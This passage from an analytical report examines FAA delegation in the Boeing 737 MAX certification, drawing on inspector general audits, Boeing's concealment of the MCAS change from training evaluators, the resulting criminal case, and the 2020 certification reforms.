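The 787's lithium batteries are a more mixed case, because weak FAA oversight and delegation both contributed to the decision not to enclose them. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, testified that a colleague had proposed enclosing the batteries in a steel container. FAA managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's ODA, which concluded that no enclosure was necessary. After batteries failed on two aircraft in January 2013, the FAA grounded the 787 and then required an enclosure.

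The FAA may also have delegated work because it was short of time. In June 2019, three months after the MAX's grounding, an FAA employee objected in a memo that managers were delegating a 787 safety assessment because the agency could not "support the airplane delivery schedule." If the employee was right, the FAA was letting a manufacturer's schedule influence which work it delegated.

### Which failure did the staff find?

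Boeing's failures of execution are the easiest to identify. The company knowingly delivered aircraft with an alert that did not work, and its employees planned to describe MCAS in a way that would attract less scrutiny. The FAA also had failures. Its flight test staff knew that Boeing had extended MCAS to low speed but did not tell other FAA staff. After the first crash, the agency's leaders let the MAX keep flying despite a risk analysis that predicted more accidents.

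Other findings point to the system's design. Unit members had no general duty to report safety concerns to the FAA, and the ODA programme had made informal contact with the agency harder. No central authority at the FAA oversaw the whole MAX certification. Different Boeing managers might have volunteered more information, but the FAA would still have depended on their willingness to do so.

The argument that delegation failed in principle rests largely on the word "inherent". If the conflict of interest comes from the manufacturer employing the person who makes the finding, better reporting channels can reduce the harm but cannot remove the conflict. The House staff instead located the "fundamental flaws" in the "implementation and operation" of the ODA programme, and noted that aviation authorities around the world delegate to manufacturers' employees. They wanted the FAA to train unit members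 better, supervise them more closely, give them a direct way to raise concerns and remove those who served the company's interests.

These changes would repair delegation, and the Republicans who had rejected the report's verdict on the system were willing to support some similar ones. The bill that Sam Graves and DeFazio introduced later that month also contained new requirements to disclose safety-critical information, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *T&I Leaders Unveil Bipartisan Legislation to Strengthen FAA's Certification Process* (2020).

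## What did inspector general audits find before and after the crashes?

Years before the MAX crashes, the Transportation Department's inspector general described several weaknesses that later reviews also found in the FAA's oversight of Boeing. In 2011 auditors reported that the FAA was giving up control over who made findings on its behalf and was missing problems in manufacturers' certification plans. In 2015 they reported that the agency did not know how many people it needed to oversee Boeing. In 2021, after the crashes, they concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process for the MAX, but that the process had serious gaps and Boeing's unit members were not independent enough. The early audits are good evidence that the system was badly designed, but they cannot show that its faults caused the crashes.

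### What an inspector general does

Federal inspectors general work inside government departments but report to Congress as well as to the department's head. The DOT Office of Inspector General traces its role to the Inspector General Act of 1978. In fiscal year 2025, it issued 49 audit reports with 233 recommendations. It can recommend that the FAA make changes but cannot order it to.

Auditors begin with a defined question and choose a sample of offices or companies to examine. They compare what they find with a standard, often the agency's own policy, and recommend ways to correct any shortfalls. The agency replies in writing and gives dates for the changes it accepts. The inspector general tracks each recommendation until the agency has acted on it.

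Auditors are better placed than an expert panel or the House investigators to check whether a weakness exists at several companies, and to return years later to see whether the FAA has fixed it. An expert panel can judge a design in more technical depth, and the House investigators could read Boeing's emails to learn who knew what.

Members of Congress worried about delegation requested both early audits. Representative Daniel Lipinski requested the first, partly because he was concerned that the FAA's programmes might conflict with the law, but the auditors found no conflict. Peter DeFazio, who later led the House investigation of the MAX, requested the second. The finding against Lipinski's suspicion suggests that the members who requested the audits did not determine their conclusions.

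### 2011: who chose the unit members?

The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Needs To Strengthen Its Risk Assessment and Oversight Approach* (2011) drew on visits to five of the FAA's ten aircraft certification offices and to three manufacturers: Boeing, Cessna and Bombardier-Learjet. Auditors interviewed managers, engineers and unit members, and examined the members' qualifications. The ODA programme had been fully in force only since November 2009, so the auditors were partly judging how it was likely to work.

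The FAA approved each person a company appointed under earlier forms of organisational delegation. Under ODA, it approved the company's selection process instead, and after a transition of up to two years the company could choose unit members without the FAA's agreement. Only three of the five offices checked candidates against the FAA's database of past performance. FAA managers and engineers disagreed about whether they had to keep checking after the transition.

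At one manufacturer, FAA engineers wanted to remove a unit member who had found that an aircraft complied with the fuel system rules. The engineers thought the unit member had ignored wording that clearly showed it did not. The company disagreed and took nearly a year to suspend the unit member's authority, during which the person kept approving certification data for the FAA. A company also promoted an engineer to a management post in its ODA, although FAA evaluations had recorded a "consistent lack of integrity" and advised against ever giving the engineer such a role.

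The DOT Office of Inspector General's worst examples show that the FAA could have strong objections to a unit member and still take a long time to act, which is a weakness in the rules whichever company was involved. The examples seem to come from only one of the three manufacturers visited, which the office did not name, so they cannot show that bad appointments were common.

The auditors then went through the FAA's own audits from 2005 to 2008 and found 45 cases in which the agency had not carefully reviewed a certification plan in advance. One manufacturer's plan did not show compliance with flight control design rules. Another manufacturer had no evidence that it had ever performed critical tests on a new engine component. The auditors did not report how many plans the FAA had reviewed in total, so the 45 cases do not give a failure rate.

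All of these cases predated ODA, but the auditors expected similar problems under the new programme because the FAA's oversight methods had barely changed. The FAA had set up a new kind of office for its largest ODA holders, including Boeing, but engineers there were unsure of their role. In its reply, the FAA described Boeing's office, the BASOO, as a new organisational structure and "not a new oversight structure."

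### A tool that could not tell risks apart

The FAA had also introduced software to help its engineers decide which projects needed their attention. Engineers answered questions about how likely a company was to break the rules and how serious the consequences would be, and the software gave the project a risk score from 1 to 5. The FAA did not intend to review data from low-risk projects.

According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, the tool did not meet seven of the nine principles in the FAA's own policy on risk assessment. It rated breaking the rule on critical flight controls as no more serious than breaking the rule requiring a no-smoking sign. It rated one project as low risk even though the company was new and needed closer supervision. Assessments could take weeks or months because the software kept freezing. The FAA withdrew the tool in August 2009, and in the meantime its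 engineers relied on their own judgement.

Their judgement may well have been better than the software's. The tool measured the risk that a design would fail to comply with regulations, so even a perfect version could have missed a dangerous design that complied with every rule.

The FAA accepted the recommendations in full or in part, but said that keeping every unit member's name in a database was impractical. It offered to record only those whom companies had removed for poor performance. The auditors objected that someone with a poor record could leave before being removed and then reappear elsewhere.

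### 2015: staffing and oversight

The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015) covers a broader sample. The auditors randomly selected five of the 46 manufacturers that held ODAs in April 2014 (Boeing, Gulfstream, Bell Helicopter, C&D Zodiac and PATS Aircraft) and added an engine maker, General Electric. They also visited the six FAA offices that oversaw these companies. The audit ran from May 2014 to August 2015, while Boeing was developing the MAX.

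The FAA's staffing model used the average time its staff spent overseeing an ODA, regardless of the company's size or the complexity of its projects. The model left out the BASOO because managers considered Boeing unusual and wanted to improve the rest of the model first. The FAA therefore did not know whether the BASOO, its largest ODA oversight office with about 40 staff, had enough people. Team leaders at four of the six offices were worried about staffing and had projects waiting for approval. A manager at one office asked for more staff and was told to borrow some from another office, and negotiating the initial agreement took about six months.

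When FAA staff did inspect companies, they often focused on trivial matters. They had to complete an 18-item checklist every year and a team audit every two years. About half of the 123 findings from the team audits at five companies were minor, such as a document that used a company's marketing name instead of its official name. The FAA and one company took more than a year to settle a dispute about informal notes left in a project folder. Manufacturers also complained about the focus on trivial matters.

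Of the 159 FAA inspectors and engineers on the six teams, 70 had not completed the minimum number of inspections in fiscal year 2014. Many had misunderstood the requirement. Officials at headquarters expected every team member to complete at least one checklist item, while the teams thought one inspection for each technical specialty was enough. The shortfall was therefore due at least partly to unclear guidance, which is a different weakness from staff failing to do their jobs.

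One FAA inspector was responsible for nearly 400 company employees who made findings on the agency's behalf, and reviewed the work of nine. The inspector general's statistician thought a proper sample would have been almost 60, enough to estimate a proportion to within 10 percentage points with 90 per cent confidence. The standard formula for a yes-or-no question first gives the sample needed from a very large group:

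1.645² × 0.25 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 68.

Here 1.645 is the multiplier for 90 per cent confidence, and 0.25 is the greatest possible variance in the answers. Adjusting for a group of only 400 gives

68 ÷ (1 + 67/400) ≈ 58.

With nine people, the margin of error would be roughly 27 percentage points in either direction. A small sample can be useful if an inspector deliberately chooses the people doing the riskiest work. But this inspector based the choice partly on limits on resources and travel, and the FAA gave no guidance on how to choose.

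Oversight was thinnest at suppliers. The six companies had 411 people making findings for the FAA at suppliers' sites, 101 of them abroad, and the agency reviewed the work of 16, or 4 per cent. All 16 belonged to one company. Four other companies had a combined 154 such people, and the FAA reviewed none of their work. At one fuselage supplier, the FAA did not oversee any of these people in fiscal year 2014.

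The auditors also found employees' concerns about undue pressure recorded in four of the self-audits that ODA companies must send to the FAA. FAA offices did not consistently use such reports to decide where to look more closely. The DOT Office of Inspector General did not identify the companies or say how many employees had complained, but the reports show that the FAA was already receiving warnings about pressure before Boeing's 2016 survey.

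The inspector general made nine recommendations. The FAA agreed with six and partly with the other three. In response to one, it promised to develop tools for directing oversight to the riskiest work by 31 March 2017. It certified the MAX on 8 March, three weeks before that deadline. In 2018, Congress told the FAA to delegate more. The recommendation on oversight tools was still open in May 2024, more than seven years after the deadline, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's status record, *Develop and implement system-based evaluation criteria and risk-based tools* (2015).

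FAA staff also gave warnings through their unions, whose February 2017 dissent, *Aircraft Certification “Transformation”*, had a section on shortfalls in the oversight of Boeing's ODA and the need for staff dedicated to overseeing designees.

### 2021: a sound procedure and a bad result

After the crashes, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2020) examined the MAX's certification and published a timeline in June 2020. The office made no recommendations in it, but noted that concerns about ODA "not specific to the 737 MAX 8" may have affected the aircraft's certification. It published the full audit on 24 February 2021.

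The DOT Office of Inspector General found, as the Special Committee had, that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but unlike the committee, it treated this as a reason to change the process. It concluded that limitations in the FAA's guidance and procedures had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The guidance did not adequately explain how to assess new technology in an existing aircraft model, and poor communication made the problem worse.

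*Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that the FAA relied on manufacturers to tell it which changes from earlier models were significant. Boeing did not identify MCAS as significant, so the FAA did not focus on it. Boeing could therefore, intentionally or not, keep MCAS from closer attention without breaking a rule.

FAA engineers began asking Boeing detailed questions about MCAS only in January 2019, more than two months after the Lion Air crash. They drafted a report concluding that the safety assessment did not give an independent reviewer enough information to fully understand how MCAS worked or how it might affect other systems. FAA managers were still reviewing the draft when the second MAX crashed. They never finished the report because they considered it "overtaken by events."

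The audit found that the FAA still had not adopted a risk-based approach to overseeing ODAs, more than five years after the inspector general had recommended one. The BASOO had 47 staff, including 25 engineers and technical project managers. Its engineers struggled to balance certifying aircraft with overseeing Boeing, and the auditors, quoted by Gates, described the office's culture as "driven by the demand to meet certification schedules."

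According to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021), the auditors acknowledged the FAA's admirable long-term safety record and said the agency was taking significant action to correct the weaknesses. But they were not convinced that the FAA's existing structure could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing's ODA.

The inspector general's auditors may have had an incomplete view of the FAA. After a twenty-month investigation of whistleblowers' complaints, Senate Commerce Committee staff reported that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes. The allegation is tentative, but auditors depend on an agency's records and interviews, so any obstruction would have made the FAA's failures harder to find.

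### Engineers who approved their own work

The most important new finding about delegation was that Boeing's unit members were not always independent of the designs they approved. World of Aviation quotes the auditors as confirming "instances where the same company engineer worked on a particular design" and then approved it as a unit member. FAA and Boeing representatives both acknowledged this in interviews.

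Approving one's own design is a more serious conflict than working for the manufacturer. Engineers who do so probably bring the same assumptions to the review, even if nobody pressures them, whereas a colleague may feel pressure from their common employer but can still notice something they missed. The FAA could have prevented this conflict within the ODA system by requiring a different unit member to make the finding, so it is better evidence against the programme's design than against delegation itself.

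The inspector general did not report how often engineers approved their own work or say that it had happened with MCAS, and said only that the arrangement "may not provide enough independence." But Boeing's procedures allowed it, and rules that let engineers approve their own designs are flawed even if most engineers never do it.

The auditors also cited documented cases of Boeing managers pressing unit members to make findings quickly, without enough time for review. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that Boeing had recently agreed to a $1.21 million settlement covering two FAA cases. In one, the FAA alleged that Boeing had structured its ODA improperly and put undue pressure on unit members or interfered with their work. The other included an allegation of pressure over an airworthiness inspection. Boeing settled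 without a court finding on the allegations, but they suggest misconduct as well as weak rules.

### What happened to the 14 recommendations

The inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021, and the FAA agreed to all of them. They covered the certification of new systems on older aircraft, assumptions about pilots' reaction times, and unit members' conflicting duties. They also included a process for manufacturers to tell the FAA when they changed a safety assessment. With such a process in 2016, Boeing would have had a clearer duty to report changes like the extension of MCAS to low speed, but only if it recognised that its assessment needed changing.

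Boeing (2021) responded that it had cooperated fully and was already making progress on several recommendations, for example by introducing a company-wide safety management system. The FAA set a target almost five years away for many of its changes because it wanted to coordinate them with foreign regulators.

In June 2026 the federal oversight site still listed two of the DOT Office of Inspector General's 14 recommendations as open. One was for the FAA to update the Changed Product Rule to deal with technological advances and with the exceptions that let manufacturers use older standards. The other was to clarify procedures for the Aircraft Evaluation Group, the FAA staff who help decide what training pilots need. The group was to record its approvals formally, document its operational flight tests and follow the same procedures in every office.

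Both concern problems central to the MAX. The FAA chartered an advisory committee on the Changed Product Rule in April 2024. The committee reported in December 2024 but asked for more time to develop examples of how to classify design changes. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2026) was still adding recommendations for revising the rule in July 2026, more than nine years after the FAA certified the MAX.

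The other twelve recommendations were no longer listed as open, which suggests that the FAA did what it had promised, but not necessarily that its changes worked. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) audited the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production and found that the agency still had difficulty with allegations of undue pressure.

### How much the early warnings prove

After a crash, reviewers know which system failed and can search for weaknesses around it. They will probably find some, because most large organisations have overworked offices and confusing paperwork. They might find the same weaknesses if the crash had been a freak event. The 2011 and 2015 audits could not have been influenced by hindsight in this way, because they took place before Boeing extended MCAS to low speed and before the crashes.

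The early audits also covered several companies, so Boeing's conduct cannot explain everything they found. The FAA, not Boeing, was responsible for the weaknesses in its checklist and staffing model and for failing to inspect people at other companies' suppliers. These weaknesses were part of the system that every ODA holder worked under.

However, inspectors general nearly always find something wrong. The Transportation Department's office averaged almost five recommendations per audit in fiscal year 2025, and most of the programmes it criticises do not later have a disaster. A critical audit is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the value of the early findings depends on how closely they match what later went wrong with the MAX.

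| Finding before the crashes | What happened with the MAX | How close is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| FAA engineers missed gaps in certification plans, including one on flight controls (2011) | FAA engineers did not understand MCAS | Partial: the earlier plans had visible gaps, while Boeing's MCAS documents described an older version |
| The FAA lacked reliable tools for finding the riskiest work (2011 and 2015) | The FAA concentrated on other features and delegated the MCAS safety documents | Close, but any tool would have relied on Boeing's description of MCAS |
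| The FAA did not know how many staff its Boeing office needed (2015) | The office had 24 engineers for five aircraft families | Close |
| Company self-audits recorded concerns about undue pressure (2015) | In Boeing's 2016 survey, 39 per cent of respondents perceived undue pressure or the potential for it | Close, but there is no proof that pressure changed a finding on MCAS |

The early auditors did not question assumptions about how fast pilots react, or warn that a company might change a design without updating its safety assessment. Those problems lay in the certification rules, which the auditors had not set out to examine. Their warnings are therefore strong evidence that the FAA oversaw delegation badly, but much weaker evidence about whether its rules for judging an aircraft were adequate.

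The FAA's slow response could also count as a failure of execution, because its managers did not keep their promises. But the agency had several leaders between 2015 and 2024, and the recommendation on risk-based tools stayed open under all of them, so replacing the managers again would probably not have been enough.

An audit can show that a safeguard is weak, but not that the weakness caused an accident, because even a well-staffed office may miss a dangerous flaw. Systems-based oversight, the remedy that the inspector general recommended in 2015, might even have made MCAS harder to notice. Under this approach, FAA engineers would spend less time on individual projects and more time checking whether a company's procedures were sound, while stepping in directly on new and risky designs. Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system, so FAA staff could have had even less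 reason to examine it.

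## Would FAA staff have caught the flaw without delegation?

FAA staff might have caught the flaw, but probably not if delegation had been the only thing to change. They would still have received documents late in the project that described an older version of MCAS, and would have judged them against the same guidance. Even in work the FAA did itself, its staff decided how much training MAX pilots needed without knowing how MCAS had changed, partly because, as Boeing later admitted, two of the company's pilots deceived them.

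### What the international panel believed

The Joint Authorities Technical Review stated its "belief" that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would likely have led to a safer design. It listed this among its findings, which it defined as conclusions drawn from factual evidence. But it did not name a change the FAA would have demanded, or explain what would have led an FAA engineer to demand it, so the statement is best read as an informed judgement by experienced regulators.

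The panel's other findings give the belief some support. Guidance on fail-safe design already existed, and an FAA specialist who knew that MCAS relied on one sensor could have cited it. The panel also thought that regulators could have classed MCAS, together with related functions, as a stall identification system, because it acted near the stall after the 2016 redesign. Such a system lowers the nose to show the pilot that the wing is losing lift, and under FAA guidance a single failure must not be able to trigger it accidentally. If the FAA had classed MCAS this way, Boeing would have found the single sensor very hard to defend.

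However, the FAA had a chance to raise this question and apparently did not. Under the stall rule, testers look for a natural drop of the nose that the pilot cannot easily stop. In Boeing's tests, the pilots stopped moving the control column once another system had made it heavier, and the FAA accepted this technique. The panel doubted that the technique satisfied the rule, because the drop probably came from MCAS moving the stabiliser.

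The panel also criticised Boeing's documents as late and uninformative, so its belief makes sense only if "involvement" means more than reading and signing what Boeing sent. An engineer who had followed the design work in 2016 would probably have heard about the extension to low speed, but one who had only kept the authority to sign the final approval might not have.

An opponent of delegation could reply that delegation was why FAA engineers knew so little. The panel partly agreed, suggesting that the BASOO's engineers may have lacked the insight to assess compliance because they had not been involved enough. But engineers take years to build that knowledge, so returning the MAX's findings to them in 2016 would not have restored it. The FAA also had very few human factors experts on its certification staff, the people best placed to question whether airline pilots would react within four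 seconds.

### A decision the FAA made without delegates

The panel's belief cannot be tested directly, but the FAA made one important decision about MCAS without any of Boeing's unit members. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) with Boeing explains that the FAA had to decide both whether the MAX was airworthy and how much training its pilots would need. Entirely separate groups, with different staff and reporting lines, made these two decisions.

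The Aircraft Evaluation Group was responsible for training. It compared the MAX with the previous 737 and chose a level of training from A to E. Level B generally meant a few hours on a computer or tablet, and Level D a full-flight simulator. The group published its decision in the Flight Standardization Board report, which also specified what information about the aircraft's systems airlines had to include in their manuals and training.

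One of Boeing's design objectives was that the FAA would require no more than Level B. In June 2015 Boeing told the evaluation group that MCAS could act only in a high-speed wind-up turn, which was true at the time. The redesign then extended MCAS's speed range from about Mach 0.6–0.8 to about Mach 0.2–0.8, nearly the aircraft's entire range. Boeing told some of the FAA's airworthiness staff about the change, but not the evaluation group. On 16 August 2016 the group provisionally chose Level B, relying partly on a description that had been out of date for more than four months.

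Ending delegation would not have changed this. The group's members were government employees, and some of their FAA colleagues already had the information the group lacked. The Joint Authorities Technical Review observed that test pilots may not fully understand airline operations, that the pilots who evaluate training may not fully understand certification, and that this can limit communication between them.

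Several whistleblowers alleged that the FAA's senior management had settled on Level B before anyone evaluated the aircraft. According to the Senate Commerce Committee staff's December 2020 report, one described hearing from a colleague about a phone call in which a senior official dictated the result. An email recorded the allegation, but the colleague told investigators that they could not recall the specifics of the call, and the staff could not substantiate the claim. If the claim is true, accurate information about MCAS might not have changed the decision. The staff did conclude that some inspectors on the board had too little training.

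### How MCAS left the manual

Early Boeing drafts of the flight crew operating manual mentioned MCAS. On the day of the redesign, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove references to MCAS from the manual and from pilot training. His reason was that MCAS "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope".

The FAA had limited control over Boeing's operating manual. Its regulations require an approved flight manual containing all normal and emergency procedures. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that contradictory FAA guidance had allowed Boeing to put most procedures in the operating manual, which the FAA does not approve, so Boeing could change them without the agency's permission. That guidance would have left the same gap even if the FAA had employed everyone who certified the aircraft.

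MCAS was also removed from the board's report on training. On 15 November 2016, Forkner noticed in a simulator that MCAS was active at low speed and messaged a colleague, "I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that nobody had told them about the change. Around the same time, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, a senior Boeing engineer confirmed to Forkner that MCAS could act outside high-speed turns.

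A week after the simulator session, Boeing sent a draft of the board's report back to the FAA. In it, Forkner proposed deleting a reference to MCAS, again on the grounds that it acted outside normal flight. He repeated the request in January 2017. The FAA published the report in July 2017, requiring no more than Level B training and leaving out MCAS.

If the evaluation group had known about the redesign, it could have required airlines to tell pilots about MCAS and perhaps train them in a simulator. But it was not responsible for the design and could not have added a second sensor, so its ignorance helps explain why pilots were unprepared but not why the software was dangerous.

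### The criminal case against Boeing

On 7 January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States and filed an agreement to defer prosecution for three years. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had intentionally concealed the expansion of MCAS from the Aircraft Evaluation Group. The admitted conspiracy began in about November 2016, when the pilots discovered the change, so it does not include Forkner's first request to remove MCAS from the manual.

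Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion. Of this, $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines that had been unable to fly their aircraft, and $500 million was for the victims' families. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, the amount Boeing was thought to have saved by avoiding simulator training. Prosecutors did not require an independent monitor, partly because the misconduct was "neither pervasive across the organization" nor the work of many employees, and senior management had not facilitated it. Another reason was that other Boeing employees had told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the change.

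Prosecutors then charged Forkner with six counts of fraud and false statements. The judge dismissed two counts because MCAS did not meet the legal definition of an aircraft "part", according to *The Boeing 737MAX Criminal Trial* (2022), a set of slides by the defence lawyers, Gerger Hennessy Martin. Boeing's agreement had described MCAS as a part.

The other four counts, all of wire fraud, went to trial. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Fort Worth jury finds former Boeing test pilot not guilty* reports that Stacey Klein, an FAA official, testified that Forkner had lied about when MCAS could activate. The defence said that Boeing's engineers had never told Forkner about the change, and that the chat message was a complaint about the simulator. It also argued that the FAA knew about the change and that the change was immaterial. The jury acquitted Forkner on 23 March 2022 after deliberating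 for less than two hours.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* records that in October 2022 the court recognised relatives of the dead as crime victims, holding that the conspiracy had directly and proximately harmed them. In May 2024 the department found that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea agreement in December 2024.

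Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), signed on 29 May 2025, prosecutors agreed to seek dismissal of the charge. Boeing agreed to pay another $243.6 million penalty and $444.5 million to the families, and to spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety, about $1.14 billion in total. It also agreed to hire an independent compliance consultant. The agreement lasts two years, and prosecutors can bring the charge again if Boeing breaches it. Boeing again admitted the facts and accepted that they amounted to a crime.

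Fortune (2025) reported that the department argued a trial might end in a verdict that spared Boeing further punishment. O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He found the families' arguments compelling but said case law did not allow a court to block the dismissal merely because it disagreed about the public interest, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The families appealed. On 31 March, the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights and that it had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. It later refused to rehear the case, as *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reported in May, so Boeing has not stood trial for a crime it has admitted to twice.

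### What the deception explains

If Boeing's admission is accurate, this was a serious failure of execution that had little to do with delegation. The technical pilots dealt with the FAA as Boeing's representatives, and the FAA officials they deceived were making the decision themselves. A company willing to mislead a regulator can do so whether or not its employees make findings on the regulator's behalf.

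But the deception cannot explain most of what went wrong with MCAS. Before November 2016, Boeing had chosen the single sensor, extended MCAS to low speed and decided not to update its safety analysis. The two technical pilots did not make those decisions, and prosecutors did not accuse the people who did of fraud.

The admission should also be read with some caution because it was part of a settlement. The emails and chat messages are strong evidence of what Forkner wrote, but it is harder to establish what he understood and intended. A jury acquitted him of fraud, although that means only that prosecutors did not prove those charges beyond a reasonable doubt. Boeing also had an interest in an account that blamed the crime on only two technical pilots and cleared its senior managers.

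Even on the prosecutors' account, the FAA's procedures made the deception easier. The evaluation group relied on one team at Boeing to tell it everything relevant to training. If the FAA's airworthiness staff had routinely passed on design changes, the group would have had another way to learn about the redesign, and the technical pilots would have had much less chance of hiding it.

### What the FAA did after the first crash

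After the Lion Air crash, the FAA examined MCAS much more closely. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the crash, it ordered a change to the MAX's flight manual to give pilots a procedure for a runaway stabiliser. In December, FAA staff estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected MCAS, a figure that became public at a House hearing a year later. The agency still let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

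The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's majority staff discussed this decision under the heading "Gambling with the Public's Safety". In the FAA's defence, the estimate covered decades of flying, so it did not imply another crash within months. The November order was also supposed to reduce the risk until the software was ready. But it depended on pilots recognising the malfunction and responding correctly, much as Boeing's original safety case had. The Joint Authorities Technical Review later concluded that the crews on the accident flights had not responded as Boeing assumed. It recommended that the FAA review how it analyses risk and orders temporary measures after a fatal crash.

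This episode shows that finding a flaw and acting on it are separate problems. FAA staff recognised within weeks of the crash that MCAS was dangerous, yet the agency judged the risk acceptable for a time. An engineer who raised the same concern in 2016 would have had no crash to point to, and Boeing was close to delivering the aircraft. FAA managers overruled their specialists on the MAX's rudder cable in the same period, so they might have overruled them on MCAS too.

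### Coaching in the simulator

The FAA delegated no findings of compliance on the redesigned MCAS, so the aircraft's recertification is a partial test of how the agency performs without delegates. The Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff concluded that Boeing improperly influenced at least one FAA test during recertification.

The test measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure in a simulator. According to a whistleblower, Boeing officials reminded the two FAA pilots just before the test to "remember, get right on that pickle switch", which adjusts the stabiliser. One, a test pilot from the FAA's certification office, reacted in about four seconds, as Boeing's safety analysis assumed. The other, from the Aircraft Evaluation Group, took about 16 seconds.

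The difference is large enough to affect the safety case. The original MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in one activation, at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full activation took

2.5 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 9 seconds.

A pilot who reacted after four seconds would have interrupted the movement less than halfway through. After 16 seconds, it would already have finished.

The whistleblower also informally tested three airline crews in a simulator for the previous 737, which had no MCAS. They took seven, nine and eleven seconds to identify a runaway stabiliser, and 49 to 62 seconds to correct it. All three recovered the aircraft. Three crews are too few to establish how airline pilots usually react, but none of them came close to four seconds.

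The Senate staff concluded that FAA and Boeing officials had arranged the official test to confirm the four-second assumption. The evidence for coaching is reasonably good, because an FAA employee independently confirmed the details of the test and its results. The evidence about motive is weaker. Transportation Department lawyers prevented another employee, whom the staff believed to be the slower pilot, from answering questions about the test. The staff also dated the test inconsistently, in one place to July 2019, four months after the second crash, and in another to more than a year after that crash.

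If the account is right, Boeing influenced a test that the FAA had kept in-house. The certification pilot's quick reaction is also a reason to doubt that FAA staff would have caught the flaw without delegation. A test pilot who responds in four seconds is less likely to think four seconds unreasonable, and in 2016 the FAA would probably have relied on people with similar experience to judge Boeing's assumption.

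### Regulators abroad

Foreign regulators also let the MAX fly, though they did not employ Boeing's unit members. The Malaysian airline Malindo Air flew the first MAX passenger service in May 2017, and Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines operated the aircraft that crashed. Foreign authorities may have asked questions when they accepted the design, but they did not keep it out of service because of MCAS.

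Several foreign regulators with no stake in Boeing's schedule accepted the aircraft, but this is only modest evidence that FAA staff would have missed the problem too. An authority validating an American aircraft normally relies on much of the FAA's work and examines selected items itself, so it is less likely to find a flaw that the original documents obscure. The foreign experts who later served on the Joint Authorities Technical Review examined the FAA's certification, not their own agencies' validations. Still, the foreign approvals suggest that independence is of limited use without good information.

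### If delegation had been the only change

The best argument that FAA staff would have caught the flaw rests on the safety analysis they sent back for correction in January 2017. If the FAA had kept approval of the corrected version instead of leaving it to Boeing's ODA, its engineers would have had another chance to ask whether the analysis covered every speed at which MCAS could act. FAA flight test staff already knew MCAS could act at low speed.

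The critical report that FAA engineers drafted in 2019 strengthens this case. Its finding that Boeing's safety assessment explained too little about MCAS did not depend on evidence from a crash. A careful FAA reviewer, whose salary did not come from Boeing, could have reached the same conclusion before certification.

The engineers in 2019, however, knew where to look. In 2016 MCAS was a small part of a very large project, and Boeing's assumption about reaction time followed FAA guidance. If the FAA had taken back all the delegated work without hiring more staff, its overstretched engineers would have had even less time for MCAS.

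The disagreement is about whether an FAA engineer would have asked to see the safety analysis for MCAS at low speed. Boeing had no documented analysis, so that request could have exposed the problem. If the FAA had not delegated the work but had the same staff, documents and deadlines, someone might have asked, but it seems more likely that no one would have.

The FAA would probably have had a better chance of catching the flaw if it had kept the review of the MCAS documents in-house. Its chance would have been better still if Boeing had been required to report the redesign promptly to everyone at the agency who was relying on the old description, including the staff who decided on training. The FAA could have continued to delegate routine work with both changes in place.

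## Did the faults recur after reform, or at other manufacturers?

Some of the faults recurred at Boeing. After Congress reformed delegation in December 2020, reviewers still found complaints of undue pressure on the company's unit members, and found that the FAA was slow to deal with them. There is much less evidence from other manufacturers, but it suggests similar faults. Most of Boeing's later problems arose in its factories, so they show more about commercial pressure and FAA oversight than about how well the agency now approves new designs.

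### What the 2020 Act changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020, repealed the 2018 instruction to "delegate fully" and took back some of the control over unit members that the FAA had given to companies under ODA. Since 1 January 2022, the U.S. Code has required the FAA to approve each person a design company selects for its ODA unit. The FAA also had to assign safety advisers to supervise unit members and talk to them directly. These safeguards had existed under the older system of individual designees, according to the *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) by the Senate Commerce Committee's Democratic staff.

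Managers who put undue pressure on unit members now risk a civil penalty themselves. The U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* prohibits supervisors at companies that make transport aeroplanes, the category that includes airliners, from interfering with a unit member's work for the FAA. Interference includes giving unit members work unrelated to certification, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Act also extended federal whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers.

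Two other provisions closely match what went wrong with MCAS. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a crew command, explain how it might fail, and report significant later changes. The FAA may not delegate certification work on a safety-critical feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. If these rules had applied in 2016, Boeing would have had to report the extension of MCAS to low speed, and FAA staff would have had to consider the assumed four-second reaction time, although they might still have accepted it.

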